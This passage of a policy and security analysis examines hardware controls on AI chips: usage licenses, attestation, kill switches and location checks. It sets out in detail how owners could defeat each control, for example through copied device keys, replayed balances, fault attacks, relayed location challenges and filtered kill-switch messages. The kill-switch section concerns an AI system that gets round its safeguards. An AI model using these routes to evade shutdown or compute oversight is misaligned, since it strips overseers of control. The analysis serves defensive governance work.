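An attacker who controls any one of these ten can lift the limit. The device number is a slight exception because the attacker also needs a valid license for another chip, but anyone with one approved accelerator has such a license. The power supply is not listed separately because an attacker would use it to interfere with one of the ten. An attacker could also defeat the limit by stealing the regulator's or chipmaker's private signing key, but these keys are not on the chip.

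So this simple design has ten minimal cut sets of one component each. Suppose each component has a 95% chance of withstanding a certain attacker, and the chances are independent. The chance that all ten withstand the attacker is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Making one component perfect raises this only to 63%. If a protected boundary encloses only nine of the components, the attacker can target the tenth.

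The chances are probably not independent in a firmware design, because the code that checks licenses, keeps the record and compares the balance with usage would probably all run on the same small processor. One serious bug there could expose several entries of the tree at once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of separate license checkers on each die to avoid such single points of failure.

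On an H100, most of the ten components would be on the accelerator die, but the power circuitry and the external root-of-trust chip, which takes part in the start-up checks, are on the board. A boundary at the edge of the die would therefore be too small unless the die could do all the checks itself and safely handle bad power.

None of the ten components has to hold a secret. Reading the regulator's public key or the device number doesn't help an attacker, who has to change them. In the firmware design, the public key is part of the firmware file, so the chipmaker's signature on that file protects it. Petrie's later design builds the key into the circuit during manufacturing, so no software can replace it.

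### Remembering which licenses are spent

The record of used licenses has to survive a loss of power, but ordinary flash memory is a poor place to store it, because an owner who controls the memory can restore an earlier state in which a used license still looks unused. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, since the old record also has a valid signature.

Petrie suggests using fuses on the die, which can change only once and so cannot return to an earlier state. But an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license uses one fuse, 100 fuses over five years allow one license every 18 days on average.

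Restarts make the shortage worse. The balance disappears when the chip loses power, so each restart requires a new license and another fuse. A server that restarted once a week would run out of 100 fuses in less than two years. Petrie's later paper estimates that daily licenses over five years would require about 2,000 bits. A new chip could easily include that many, but a firmware update cannot add them to an existing chip.

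The designer could save the balance when the power goes off, which would also keep honest owners from losing most of a license in a crash. But this requires memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot. An attacker who restored an old balance would refill the allowance without another license.

A different approach needs no record. The chip generates a random number at start-up and sends it to the regulator, who issues a license valid only for that number. With 128-bit numbers and 36 trillion earlier licenses, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about

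36 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−25</sup>

In the attack tree, the random number generator replaces the record. An attacker who can make it repeat a number can reuse the license issued for that number. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness so that bias in one is not enough to make a number repeat. Every restart also requires an exchange with the regulator, which is inconvenient for a data center that keeps its machines off the internet.

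The record also depends on the power supply. Petrie notes that writing to antifuses, another kind of one-time memory, requires a high-voltage source outside the memory, which an attacker may be able to disable. The chip then could not mark a license as used. To guard against this, the chip could read the new entry back before adding the allowance. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that switching a chip off could make tampering possible. A defense that needs electricity to detect an intruder does not work while the chip is in storage, unless it has its own battery.

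### The meter and the throttle

An H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink traffic and power use. Reusing them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. Ansari thinks it would also be the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them.

The choice of what to count can create a loophole even if the counter is secure. O'Gara and colleagues list several options from the RAND report, including floating-point arithmetic, integer arithmetic, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. Floating-point and integer arithmetic can both do the matrix multiplications that AI depends on. If the meter counts only floating-point operations, an owner may be able to move work to the integer units by rewriting the program, without compromising any part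 of the chip.

Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them and partly because they correspond closely to time in use, which is simple to regulate. Counting cycles also avoids the arithmetic loophole, but each cycle counts equally toward the limit whether the program is efficient or not.

Counting cycles also reduces reliance on an accurate clock. An attacker who slows the clock that drives the computation also slows the computation, and so gains no extra computation under the limit. This works only if the meter counts cycles of the same clock that the arithmetic units use. A license that expired on a calendar date would need a clock that keeps correct time with the power off, and anyone who could set that clock back could extend the license indefinitely.

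Several meters could check each other. Petrie points out that a mismatch must have consequences, such as cancelling the remaining allowance, or an attacker could falsify one reading and ignore the disagreement. With two meters and such a penalty, the attacker must control both, so the cut set {meter A, meter B} replaces {meter A} and {meter B}. If both meters feed the same comparison, though, controlling that comparison is still enough.

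The comparison has to happen often and during operations that a workload cannot avoid. Otherwise the owner may find a way to compute without triggering it. In the later paper, Petrie recommends auditing the chip's physical layout to check that every route for computation or data passes through several license checks.

The throttle is the least developed part. O'Gara and colleagues observe that secure boot is already an extreme throttle, because a chip with unauthorized firmware doesn't start. But secure boot acts only at start-up, and a license can run out in the middle of a months-long training run. Petrie writes that defenses for the halting mechanism will depend on how the chipmaker implements it. The relevant parts of AI chips are proprietary, so nobody outside the chipmakers can yet judge how hard the throttle would be to defeat.

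### Old firmware and flawed firmware

The license rule is only as secure as the process that decides which firmware may run. Petrie's firmware design needs rollback protection, and Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, which lists this feature. The external root-of-trust chip provides it for the firmware stored on the board. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the essential security features for offline licensing.

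If the license rule is in the firmware of the GSP, the processor that manages the accelerator's resources, the start-up check on the board might not protect it. The GSP gets its firmware from the host's driver, not from the memory on the board, and Nvidia's brief does not show that the accelerator would reject an old version delivered this way.

For chips already sold, somebody also has to raise the stored minimum firmware version after installing the update. Until then, the owner can reinstall older firmware that lacks the usage limit. Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for an attestation that the minimum version has changed, and that governments or chipmakers make the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. A hostile owner who wants neither future purchases nor the warranty can decline the update, and the chip will never have a usage limit.

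Rollback protection also doesn't stop a chip from running a flawed release that is still allowed. If Nvidia signed a version with a serious bug, a chip that stayed on that version could remain exploitable indefinitely, even after Nvidia fixed the bug in a later release.

An attacker could also use a fault attack, which disturbs a chip so that a signature check passes when it should fail. Petrie proposes countering these attacks with many physically separate checks, unpredictable timing, and detectors that cancel the allowance when they sense interference.

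### Two commercial precedents

Nvidia has already sold chips with a limit that some buyers badly wanted to remove. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented the limiter's removal.

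The following month, Nvidia itself released a driver for developers that removed the limiter in some configurations. The company said the driver included internal development code by mistake and withdrew it, but this did not delete any copies people had already downloaded.

The limit depended on three components working together, so a fault in any one of them could lift it. A miner with the right configuration needed only the faulty driver, and didn't have to forge anything because the driver was genuine. An offline license would have the same weakness if the chipmaker signed and released a test version with the rule switched off. Petrie's design should be easier to get right in one respect, because it does not have to recognize a particular kind of work.

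Intel On Demand is closer to offline licensing. Customers buy licenses that unlock certain features of Intel's server processors, so the chips contain circuits their owners cannot use without a license. The RAND report compared its own scheme to Intel's, and O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel's as a licensing system already in commercial use.

The Intel example shows that a large chipmaker can issue and check licenses for data-center hardware. It is much weaker evidence that such a system would withstand a determined attacker. A customer has little reason to spend more on defeating Intel's licenses than the licenses cost, but a government that cannot get permission at any price might spend a great deal. Intel's licenses also restrict only a processor's extra features. A usage limit on an AI chip has to restrict the chip's main function, so its throttle must reach nearly all of the computing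 circuits.

### Prototypes and tests

In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six. No public prototype seems to have followed. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full implementation, and that sufficiently widespread deployment would take four more years.

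El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built a related device, a gate that lets an accelerator start only jobs that a separate authority has approved. The accelerator ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Each job was one matrix multiplication, and the small language model in the test required 210 of them per pass.

The authority encrypts the complete job and attaches a sequence number. The gate holds the job until it has verified all of it, rejects any job whose number is not newer than the last, and marks the approval as used before sending anything to the accelerator. In the test, the gate let through all 21,000 jobs with a valid approval and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had changed or resent. Checking a job delayed its start by about ten microseconds.

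This is good evidence that fixed hardware can enforce single-use permissions without modifying the accelerator or slowing it much. It covers only the first half of the licensing chain, because the gate approves individual jobs but has no meter to stop one that runs too long.

El-Hadedy also had to assume that the secret key, reset, clock and chip configuration were under trusted control, and excluded physical attacks. These assumptions are reasonable for protecting a machine against its own faulty or compromised software, but less reasonable when the owner is the attacker. A reset erases the gate's key and its memory of past jobs, so whoever controls the reset could load a different key and approve anything. In Petrie's random-number design, a reset instead helps the regulator, because it leaves the chip with no allowance and a new number.

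### Expiring permission and the "off" command

A regulator who wants to stop a chip could send it an "off" command or refuse to renew its license. Cutting the network cable blocks the command, so {network cable} is a minimal cut set for any mechanism that depends on one. Petrie favors a deadman's switch, which stops a machine unless somebody keeps acting to let it run, because there is no reliable way to reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations. An expiring license is a switch of this kind, and cutting the cable only prevents the owner from renewing it.

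*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a design meant to make an "off" command harder to intercept. The design adds a small module to the accelerator that disables or slows the chip after recognizing a 64-byte authenticated message. Forzani implemented and checked the circuit design for two graphics processors. The cryptographic part took up less than one millionth of the die area, and authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles.

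To send the message past software that might block it, Forzani hid it in ordinary-looking sentences that the AI model itself would process. But according to the thesis, statistical tests could identify these sentences. An owner could presumably filter them out or not give the chip any outside text. The module could still be useful against Forzani's main concern, an AI system that circumvents its software safeguards, because the owner would then want the command to arrive.

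An expiring license acts only after a delay. The chip keeps running until it has used its current balance and any licenses the owner has saved up. If the balance is *b* cycles, the owner has *k* unused licenses of *L* cycles each, and the chip runs at *f* cycles per second, the delay is

*T* = (*b* + *kL*) / *f*

Under Petrie's example license, a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second with a full balance and four licenses in reserve could continue for about 29 days after the regulator stopped issuing licenses. Shorter licenses and smaller reserves reduce the delay but increase the risk that an honest owner runs out. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, regulators require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

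The chip can receive a license without an internet connection. An owner can email the device numbers and carry the licenses to the machines. For the random-number version, Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or transport a storage device.

The disadvantage of an expiring license is that any failure on the regulator's side also stops the chips. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key that issues licenses, all the chips that depend on it would eventually become unusable. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If chips instead run until they receive an "off" command, losing the key leaves them all running. Which failure is worse depends on whether one worries more about a rogue training run or about cutting off a hospital or power company that relies on the chips.

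### Software on the host

Host software is the easiest place to observe how an owner uses accelerators. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service runs a program on the host that sends measurements from the accelerators to a cloud service, and Nvidia is releasing the program's source code so that customers can inspect it. In December 2025, Nvidia described such monitoring as an optional service and said that its GPUs have no "kill switches."

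Nvidia has since made the program part of its response to smuggling. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement is part of Nvidia's rules for these companies, and nothing in the announcement would make an accelerator stop working if its owner removed the program.

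An owner who controls the host can stop the program, change what it reports or install a different operating system. A usage limit that runs on the host would be just as easy to remove, so {host software} is a minimal cut set. Host software includes the driver, which the owner can rewrite while still loading genuine Nvidia firmware.

Monitoring can still deter an owner who wants to keep buying chips. If a neocloud's accelerators stop reporting, Nvidia can ask why and refuse further sales. A smuggler who has already shipped the machines elsewhere and does not expect to buy more has much less to lose.

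With a license on the chip, these reports could help enforce the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the license could be renewed only after auditors receive evidence that the owner has followed the rules. An owner who switched off the monitoring would then lose permission to compute when the current license ran out, even though the host software could not by itself stop any computation. The remaining way around the rule would be to keep the monitoring on and submit false evidence.

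## What must an attacker control to forge an attestation?

False evidence helps an owner only if the verifier accepts it. Gu and colleagues worked out what a verifier checks on an H100 in confidential mode by intercepting functions in Nvidia's driver and attestation software. Their verifier ran inside the customer's own confidential virtual machine, which is sensible for a customer deciding whether to trust a rented accelerator but poorly suited to checking on the customer.

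### One report, from request to verdict

The verifier goes through these steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. Nvidia's root key vouches for a key for the chip model, which vouches for the key Nvidia uses to enroll new chips. The enrollment key vouches for the chip's device key, and the device key vouches for the attestation key. The accelerator supplies the certificates for its own two keys, and the driver supplies the other three.
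2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply an invented chain with an invented root.
3. It checks the signatures and asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the report, which the attestation key signs. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The request should also include a new random number for the accelerator to sign, so that the owner cannot answer with an old report.
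5. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's reference manifests for them. A manifest is a signed list of the hashes that genuine copies should produce. It has its own certificate chain, which the verifier again completes with a root certificate of its own.
6. It compares the records with the manifests. A mismatch means failure. If everything matches, the customer can let the accelerator start work.

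An attestation that passes verification shows that someone with a certified key signed a list of hashes that Nvidia recognizes. A regulator who wants to use it to learn about a real machine has to make four further assumptions.

| What must be true | Components it depends on | What an attacker gains by controlling them |
|---|---|---|
| The key has never left the genuine chip | Device key on the die; Nvidia's enrollment key | Reports in the name of a real chip, or of one that doesn't exist |
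| The measurements describe what is running | Code that measures the firmware; processor that signs the report | A clean report from an accelerator running something else |
| The report belongs to the machine the verifier is talking to | Protected virtual machine; host's attestation key | One machine's accelerator passes as another's |
| The verifier's reference data are genuine | Root certificates, manifests and revocation answers | The verifier accepts altered firmware or an invented chip |

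### Where the key has been

A valid signature shows only that someone had the key. An attacker with a copy of a chip's device key can certify a new attestation key and sign any 64 records they like, with no accelerator present. Every check succeeds because the signatures are real. {device key} is therefore a minimal cut set for any claim about that chip until somebody notices the theft and Nvidia revokes the certificate.

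Some of the keys in the chain are stored away from the chip. One is the enrollment key, which Nvidia must guard because no enclosure around an accelerator protects it. Anyone who controls this key could certify device keys for accelerators that do not exist. An owner who had to account for 10,000 accelerators could then present 10,000 convincing reports from an ordinary server while the real accelerators ran elsewhere.

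The factory matters too, because the public descriptions do not establish whether any equipment there ever holds a copy of the device key.

### Measurements and running code

The verifier has to trust whatever computes the hashes. On the H100, fixed boot code starts this process, and the attestation key depends on early firmware measurements. An attacker who alters only the firmware will therefore fail the comparison. To pass, they must also control the code that measures the firmware or the processor that signs the result.

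Sources disagree about which processor signs attestation reports. According to Gu and colleagues, the device key's certificate corresponds to the boot ROM of the GSP, the processor that manages the accelerator's resources. This is more consistent with the Nvidia forum engineer's statement that GSP software signs attestation messages than with the patents, which give SEC2 sole access to the device key. If the engineer is right, an attacker may need to control only the GSP's software to forge a report.

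Attestation can also miss attacks made after start-up, because a firmware hash identifies the file the accelerator loaded at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in that firmware, the accelerator may behave differently while the hash stays the same, and a repeat check may still pass. To catch this, the chip would have to measure running code repeatedly, and the public accounts of the H100 do not describe it doing so.

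The verifier chooses manifests according to the versions named in the attestation report, so an old release with a known flaw can pass the comparison by matching its own manifest. Nvidia could revoke that manifest, or the verifier could set a minimum version. Setting a minimum is easy, and a regulator should certainly do it, since otherwise an owner could keep exploitable firmware and pass every check.

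A verifier could learn little about the accelerator's work even from a perfect set of measurements. The 64 records cover things like firmware and configuration, and they would probably look the same during a huge training run as on an idle machine. Something has to observe the job and sign a statement about it. In today's confidential computing, the software that starts jobs runs in the protected virtual machine, which the host processor measures. A claim about workloads therefore depends on the host as well.

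### Two reports and one machine

The verifier of a confidential workload needs two reports. The host processor uses its own attestation key to sign a report about the protected virtual machine. The accelerator signs the other report, which identifies the accelerator but not the server that contains it.

Software in the virtual machine connects the host's report to the accelerator's. If the host's report shows that this software is genuine, the verifier can trust it to pass on a report from the accelerator it is actually using. But the accelerator's guarantees then depend on the host's, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines both.

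In October 2025, academic researchers reported that physical access to a server's ordinary memory exposed the keys that hosts use to sign attestations. GPU attestation reports were not tied to a particular protected virtual machine, so a false claim about a GPU could pass verification.

The attack depended on the host's attestation key, which is outside the accelerator's package. An attacker who holds this key can make an unprotected machine look protected. They also need a genuine accelerator report, which anyone who owns an accelerator can get. A boundary around only the accelerator, however strong, would have left this route open.

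In *TEE.fail*, a security notice dated October 28, 2025, Intel said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It had taken the same position on earlier research into older processors, some of it by the same team. Nvidia's threat model adopts the assumptions of the host's protection, so the combined system has the same gap.

The exclusion is easier to defend for a cloud company with guards and locked rooms, although some customers buy confidential computing because they don't trust that company. In governance, it leaves out the main adversary, the host's owner. Until that changes, a regulator should not rely on a host's signature as evidence against that owner.

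How much the host attestation key matters depends on the claim being attested. If a regulator only wants to count accelerators with approved firmware, the host's key doesn't help an attacker forge the count. Each accelerator has its own device key, so 10,000 valid reports with different identities mean 10,000 chips, whichever servers they are in. But if the regulator wants to know that a particular accelerator ran a particular safety evaluation, and host software supplies the description of the job, an attacker who controls only the host's key can forge the claim, which makes {host attestation key} a minimal cut set.

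### Binding a report to its host

A designer can try to link the two reports with a shared value. The virtual machine could create a new key pair for its session with the verifier, and both processors could include the public key in the reports they sign. The verifier would then reject a report that an accelerator had signed for another session.

This would stop an attacker from reusing somebody else's report. It would do less against an owner with two servers, who could have an accelerator in one sign the value meant for the other. To prevent that, the accelerator would have to check which virtual machine it was serving before it signed. It would probably do so by checking the host's attestation, which an attacker with the host's key could also forge.

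Newer hardware supports trusted I/O, in which the host processor's protected environment authenticates an attached device and communicates with it more directly. Gu and colleagues could not test trusted I/O because it was disabled or unavailable on their platform. It should make it harder for someone who controls only the host's ordinary software to substitute a different accelerator. It probably helps much less against someone who holds the host's attestation key, because the same key signs the host's evidence about the connection.

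Verification services can also examine reports from both processors. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, accepts attestations from H100 and B200 accelerators, individually or in groups. But sending both reports to the same service does not bind them unless the service also checks something that connects them.

The more promising approach for governance is to rely less on the host. If the accelerator itself measured its work and signed the record, an attacker could not change the total by stealing the host's key. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose follows this approach. However, the accelerator can attest only to what it can observe. It can count operations, but it may not be able to distinguish whether the numbers it processes belong to a safety evaluation or to a new model.

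### The verifier's own data

An attacker who controls the reference data a verifier relies on can control the result of the check. If the attacker can replace the verifier's root certificate, an invented certificate chain will pass verification. An attacker with the key that signs manifests can add altered firmware to the approved list, and the accelerator will then pass while accurately reporting what it runs.

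The revocation check depends on the network. If a verifier accepts attestations when it gets no response to the check, an attacker who controls the network can block the request and keep using a key that Nvidia has already revoked. Rejecting attestations when there is no response prevents this, but an outage at Nvidia would then make legitimate accelerators fail.

The verifier's location matters for the same reason. In the process that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier runs in the customer's virtual machine, so an owner who controls that virtual machine can change the verifier's answer without altering the evidence. A regulator would need to receive the signed evidence and check it on its own computer.

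Nvidia would still supply the root certificates, the manifests and the revocation responses. American export officials may be comfortable with this, but a rival government using the same reports to check American compliance would have to trust an American company to certify only real chips, publish accurate manifests, revoke stolen keys, and resist its own government if asked to do otherwise. The rival could keep its own copies of the root certificates and manifests to detect later changes. It could also audit the firmware source code and confirm that the code produces the approved hashes. Neither step would reveal a secretly certified chip.

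### From delay to distance

Location verification is meant to show only that a particular chip is near a particular place. A landmark server sends the chip an unpredictable number and measures the time until the signed reply arrives.

If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark can be no more than

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. The result is halved because the signal has to travel both ways.

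Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip belongs in a data center just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther still. The chip therefore can't be in either place, but it could be in Bangkok or Jakarta.

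Each extra millisecond of delay, including time the chip spends signing, adds 150 km to the bound. Leaving the signing time in makes the bound looser but harder to exploit. If the verifier subtracted the usual signing time, an attacker who signed faster than usual could make the chip appear 150 km closer for every millisecond saved.

Slowing the reply does not help a smuggler. Adding another 10 milliseconds extends the bound to 3,000 km, far enough to include much of southern China. The reply then no longer shows that the chip is in Malaysia, and the regulator can investigate. Forwarding the challenge to a chip in China also fails, because the time the message takes to travel there and back delays the reply.

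An attacker who copies a chip's device key can defeat the location check. A computer in Malaysia with the copied key can answer the landmark within the time limit while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The landmark correctly measures the distance to that computer, not to the chip.

If the challenges were predictable, an attacker could get a similar result without copying the key by having the chip sign its answers in advance. The landmark's random number generator therefore needs protection, as do its clock and recorded position.

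The register of where each chip is supposed to be also matters, because an attacker who can edit it doesn't have to forge anything. They can change a chip's approved location to match where it actually is. The host's attestation key, however, doesn't matter here, because the owner's server only carries the messages. It can delay or block them, but the delay itself ties the response to a location.

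*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes addressing copied keys by identifying each chip from its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored secret. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is encouraging, but a small number of chips is easier to tell apart than hundreds of thousands, and telling chips apart is a different problem from stopping an owner who tries to imitate one.

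The fingerprint would also have to be part of the timed exchange. Otherwise a nearby computer could answer the challenge while the distant chip supplied the fingerprint. If taking the fingerprint added 100 milliseconds, the bound on the chip's distance would grow by 15,000 km and be useless, so the fingerprint's speed may matter as much as its accuracy.

### Viability and cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that software-only timing checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap to put on chips in the near future. It argued that timing would be harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though less precise. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data center, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

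*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judge that location verification could be deployed at a "feasible but non-trivial cost." They expect it to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but think its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

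Feldgoise explained the comparison in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner, published in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It considered physical inspections, mailed-in chips, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed challenges met all four criteria. The others failed the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

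The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed challenges. This is strong evidence about cost if the scenarios represent smugglers well. It is weaker evidence about a government that can copy device keys, because timed challenges would not detect its diverted chips at any price.

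CSET recommends using timed challenges to find suspicious chips and physical inspections to follow up. This saves money because inspectors visit only sites where there is a lead. But if an attacker uses a copied key to answer the challenge from the right place, there is no lead, so {device key} remains a minimal cut set despite these inspections. If inspectors also visited some sites at random, a smuggler would need both the device key and a way to fool the inspector. The smuggler in Malaysia used a local data center to fool inspectors, so random visits would have to check the chips' identities, not just count them.

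CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip designers or trusted third parties. For the landmarks and reporting servers, CSET prefers a certified third party, to avoid conflicts of interest. That seems right, because a chipmaker that runs the landmarks controls the evidence about its own customers and may lose sales if it finds violations.

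Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which attributes the figure to CSET. Light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even small delays in signing or routing use up that margin. An accuracy of 20 miles is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell an approved data center from an unapproved one across town.

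### What Fleet Intelligence verifies

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a location check in wide use. Nvidia says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not announced when it would start requiring neoclouds to use it, which models would be covered, or what would happen to operators that declined.

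The identity check closely resembles the H100 process. According to Nvidia's introduction to the service, a program on the host collects signed measurements from the accelerator and sends them to a remote Nvidia service, which compares them with the reference manifests and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. Because the comparison happens on Nvidia's computers, an owner can't change the result by altering a local verifier. This is an improvement over a check inside the customer's virtual machine.

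Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators. It can monitor an H100's temperature, power and errors, but it doesn't verify the chip's identity, even though an H100 can sign reports in confidential mode. This may be partly because attestation in Fleet Intelligence is for systems with confidential mode off, according to Nvidia's installation guide.

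Those systems have no confidential virtual machine linked to the accelerator, so the accelerator's report does not verify the host software that passes it on. An owner who alters the host program cannot change the accelerator's signed measurements without invalidating the signature. But Nvidia's introduction describes signatures only for the attestation evidence. The other measurements, including those of the host and network, may be only as reliable as the computer that sends them.

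Nvidia does not explain in its announcement or introduction how the service determines location. The introduction mentions grouping machines that the customer enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but the customer could have entered that location manually. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export* reports that the service uses server telemetry and communication delays.

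How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence determines location affects what an attacker must control to fool it. If independent landmarks time the accelerator's signed responses, a smuggler has to copy a device key for every chip moved. If the service relies on the location or delays that the host reports, control of the host software is enough, and the chip's owner already has that. Nvidia should publish which method the service uses before Congress or BIS treats it as location verification.

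Older chips will be a problem in either case. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. Many were probably H100s or other chips that cannot attest through the service, and their new owners have no reason to install it. A smuggled Blackwell's failure to report would give Nvidia or BIS a lead only if one of them had kept a list of which accelerators should be reporting and from where.

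## Which components can stay outside the boundary if their data are signed or encrypted?

An owner's server doesn't need physical protection to carry a license or a chip's signed report, because the recipient checks the signature and would detect any change. Many other components could stay outside the protected boundary for the same reason, which would help because physically protecting one chip package is much easier than protecting a whole server. But cryptography protects data only in certain ways, and it always depends on a few components that do need physical protection.

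### Four properties

Confidentiality means only the intended parties can read the data. Integrity means the receiver can detect any change an outsider makes. Freshness means the receiver can tell a current message or stored value from an old copy. Availability means the data arrive, or the component works, when needed.

A computing license needs no confidentiality, because an attacker gains nothing by reading it. It does need integrity, so that the owner can't increase the allowance, and freshness, so that they can't reuse the same license every week. It also needs availability, because otherwise it won't arrive.

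| Property | What cryptography contributes | What still needs physical protection | What an attacker gains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Encryption makes data unreadable without a key | The key, and any place where the data are in readable form | Secret keys or model weights |
| Integrity | A signature or authentication tag exposes changes | The circuit that checks, and the key it checks with | Altered firmware or a larger license |
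| Freshness | A counter or random number inside the signed data | The receiver's own counter or random number generator | Reuse of a license, or a return to old firmware |
| Availability | Nothing | The component, its power and its connections | A blocked stop command or a missing report |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how an accelerator gets the first three properties on its link to the host. The sender encrypts each message with a shared key and a number that changes every time, so identical messages look different on the link. It also attaches an authentication tag, a short code that only somebody with the key can compute. The receiver uses its own count instead of any number the sender supplies, so if an attacker records a message and sends it again, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

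The count therefore needs as much protection as the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that reusing a number even once with the same key could let an attacker work out the key. Release notes from Nvidia (2025) describe an H100 mode that cannot replace its keys while running, so an application crashes when the numbers run out. Crashing is the right way to fail because continuing would mean reusing numbers, but it sacrifices availability to keep the other properties.

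A component can safely stay outside the boundary if the chip detects altered and outdated data from it, and if the owner is worse off when messages from it don't arrive. The second condition is needed because a signature can't make a message arrive if the owner cuts the power or the network. The designer can only decide what happens when a message is missing.

### The firmware chip on the board

Suppose an attacker can read, rewrite or replace the flash memory that holds an accelerator's firmware. The accelerator can still start safely if the die does the following:

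1. It copies the firmware into its own memory, so that nobody can swap the contents after the check.
2. It checks the signature on the copy with a public key that it holds itself.
3. It compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored on the die.
4. It refuses to start if either check fails.

The attacker can then erase the firmware, which only disables the accelerator, or read it to look for bugs. Encryption would make the firmware harder to read, but a mechanism that rival states can audit shouldn't depend on secret code.

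The H100 may not meet the third condition, because its documented rollback protection comes from the external root-of-trust chip. If the die has no version counter of its own, an attacker who controls only that chip could run old signed firmware, though not firmware they had written themselves. A counter on the die would remove this reason for putting the external chip inside the boundary.

Values that change are harder to store outside the boundary than firmware is. For example, an owner who has spent a license's balance would like to restore the old one. The chip could keep the balance in external flash if it attached a serial number and a tag made with a secret key that never leaves the die. Only the key and the latest serial number would have to stay inside the boundary. An attacker who put back an old balance would also put back its old serial number, so the chip would reject it.

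However, each save uses one step of the counter. Saving every hour for five years takes 24 × 365 × 5 = 43,800 steps, far more than the 2,000 or so fuse bits that Petrie estimated for daily licenses. The designer would have to put the counter in rewritable non-volatile memory on the die or save less often. The chip should also deduct each hour before it starts computing. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power just before every save and get almost an hour of uncounted computing each time.

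### The host as a carrier

Host software can deliver firmware, licenses and location challenges, and carry the chip's signed answers back. It can still choose among several genuine messages, so each kind of message needs its own protection against reuse. But a signature on a statement the host makes itself, such as a driver's description of a job, proves only who sent the statement.

The owner can store evidence about workloads. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme, which they credit to Shavit, that takes snapshots of an accelerator's memory at random times. Secure hardware keeps a hash of each snapshot, and the developer keeps the snapshot. During an audit, the developer hands over the snapshots, along with the code and input data that explain how the memory changed from one to the next. The auditor checks the snapshots against the hashes.

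The boundary has to hold very little, because a common type of hash is 32 bytes long, while an H100 can have 80 gigabytes of memory. The developer cannot edit a snapshot without changing its hash, but they can delete it. The auditor therefore has to treat a missing snapshot as a violation, and an honest developer would need good backups. The scheme also exposes the developer's work to the auditor, which may rule it out when the two are rivals.

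### Tests of the path between host and accelerator

Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 in confidential mode protects its traffic from a hostile host. The traffic passes through a staging buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the host can read and write. The researchers identified six kinds of traffic from recordings of Nvidia's drivers.

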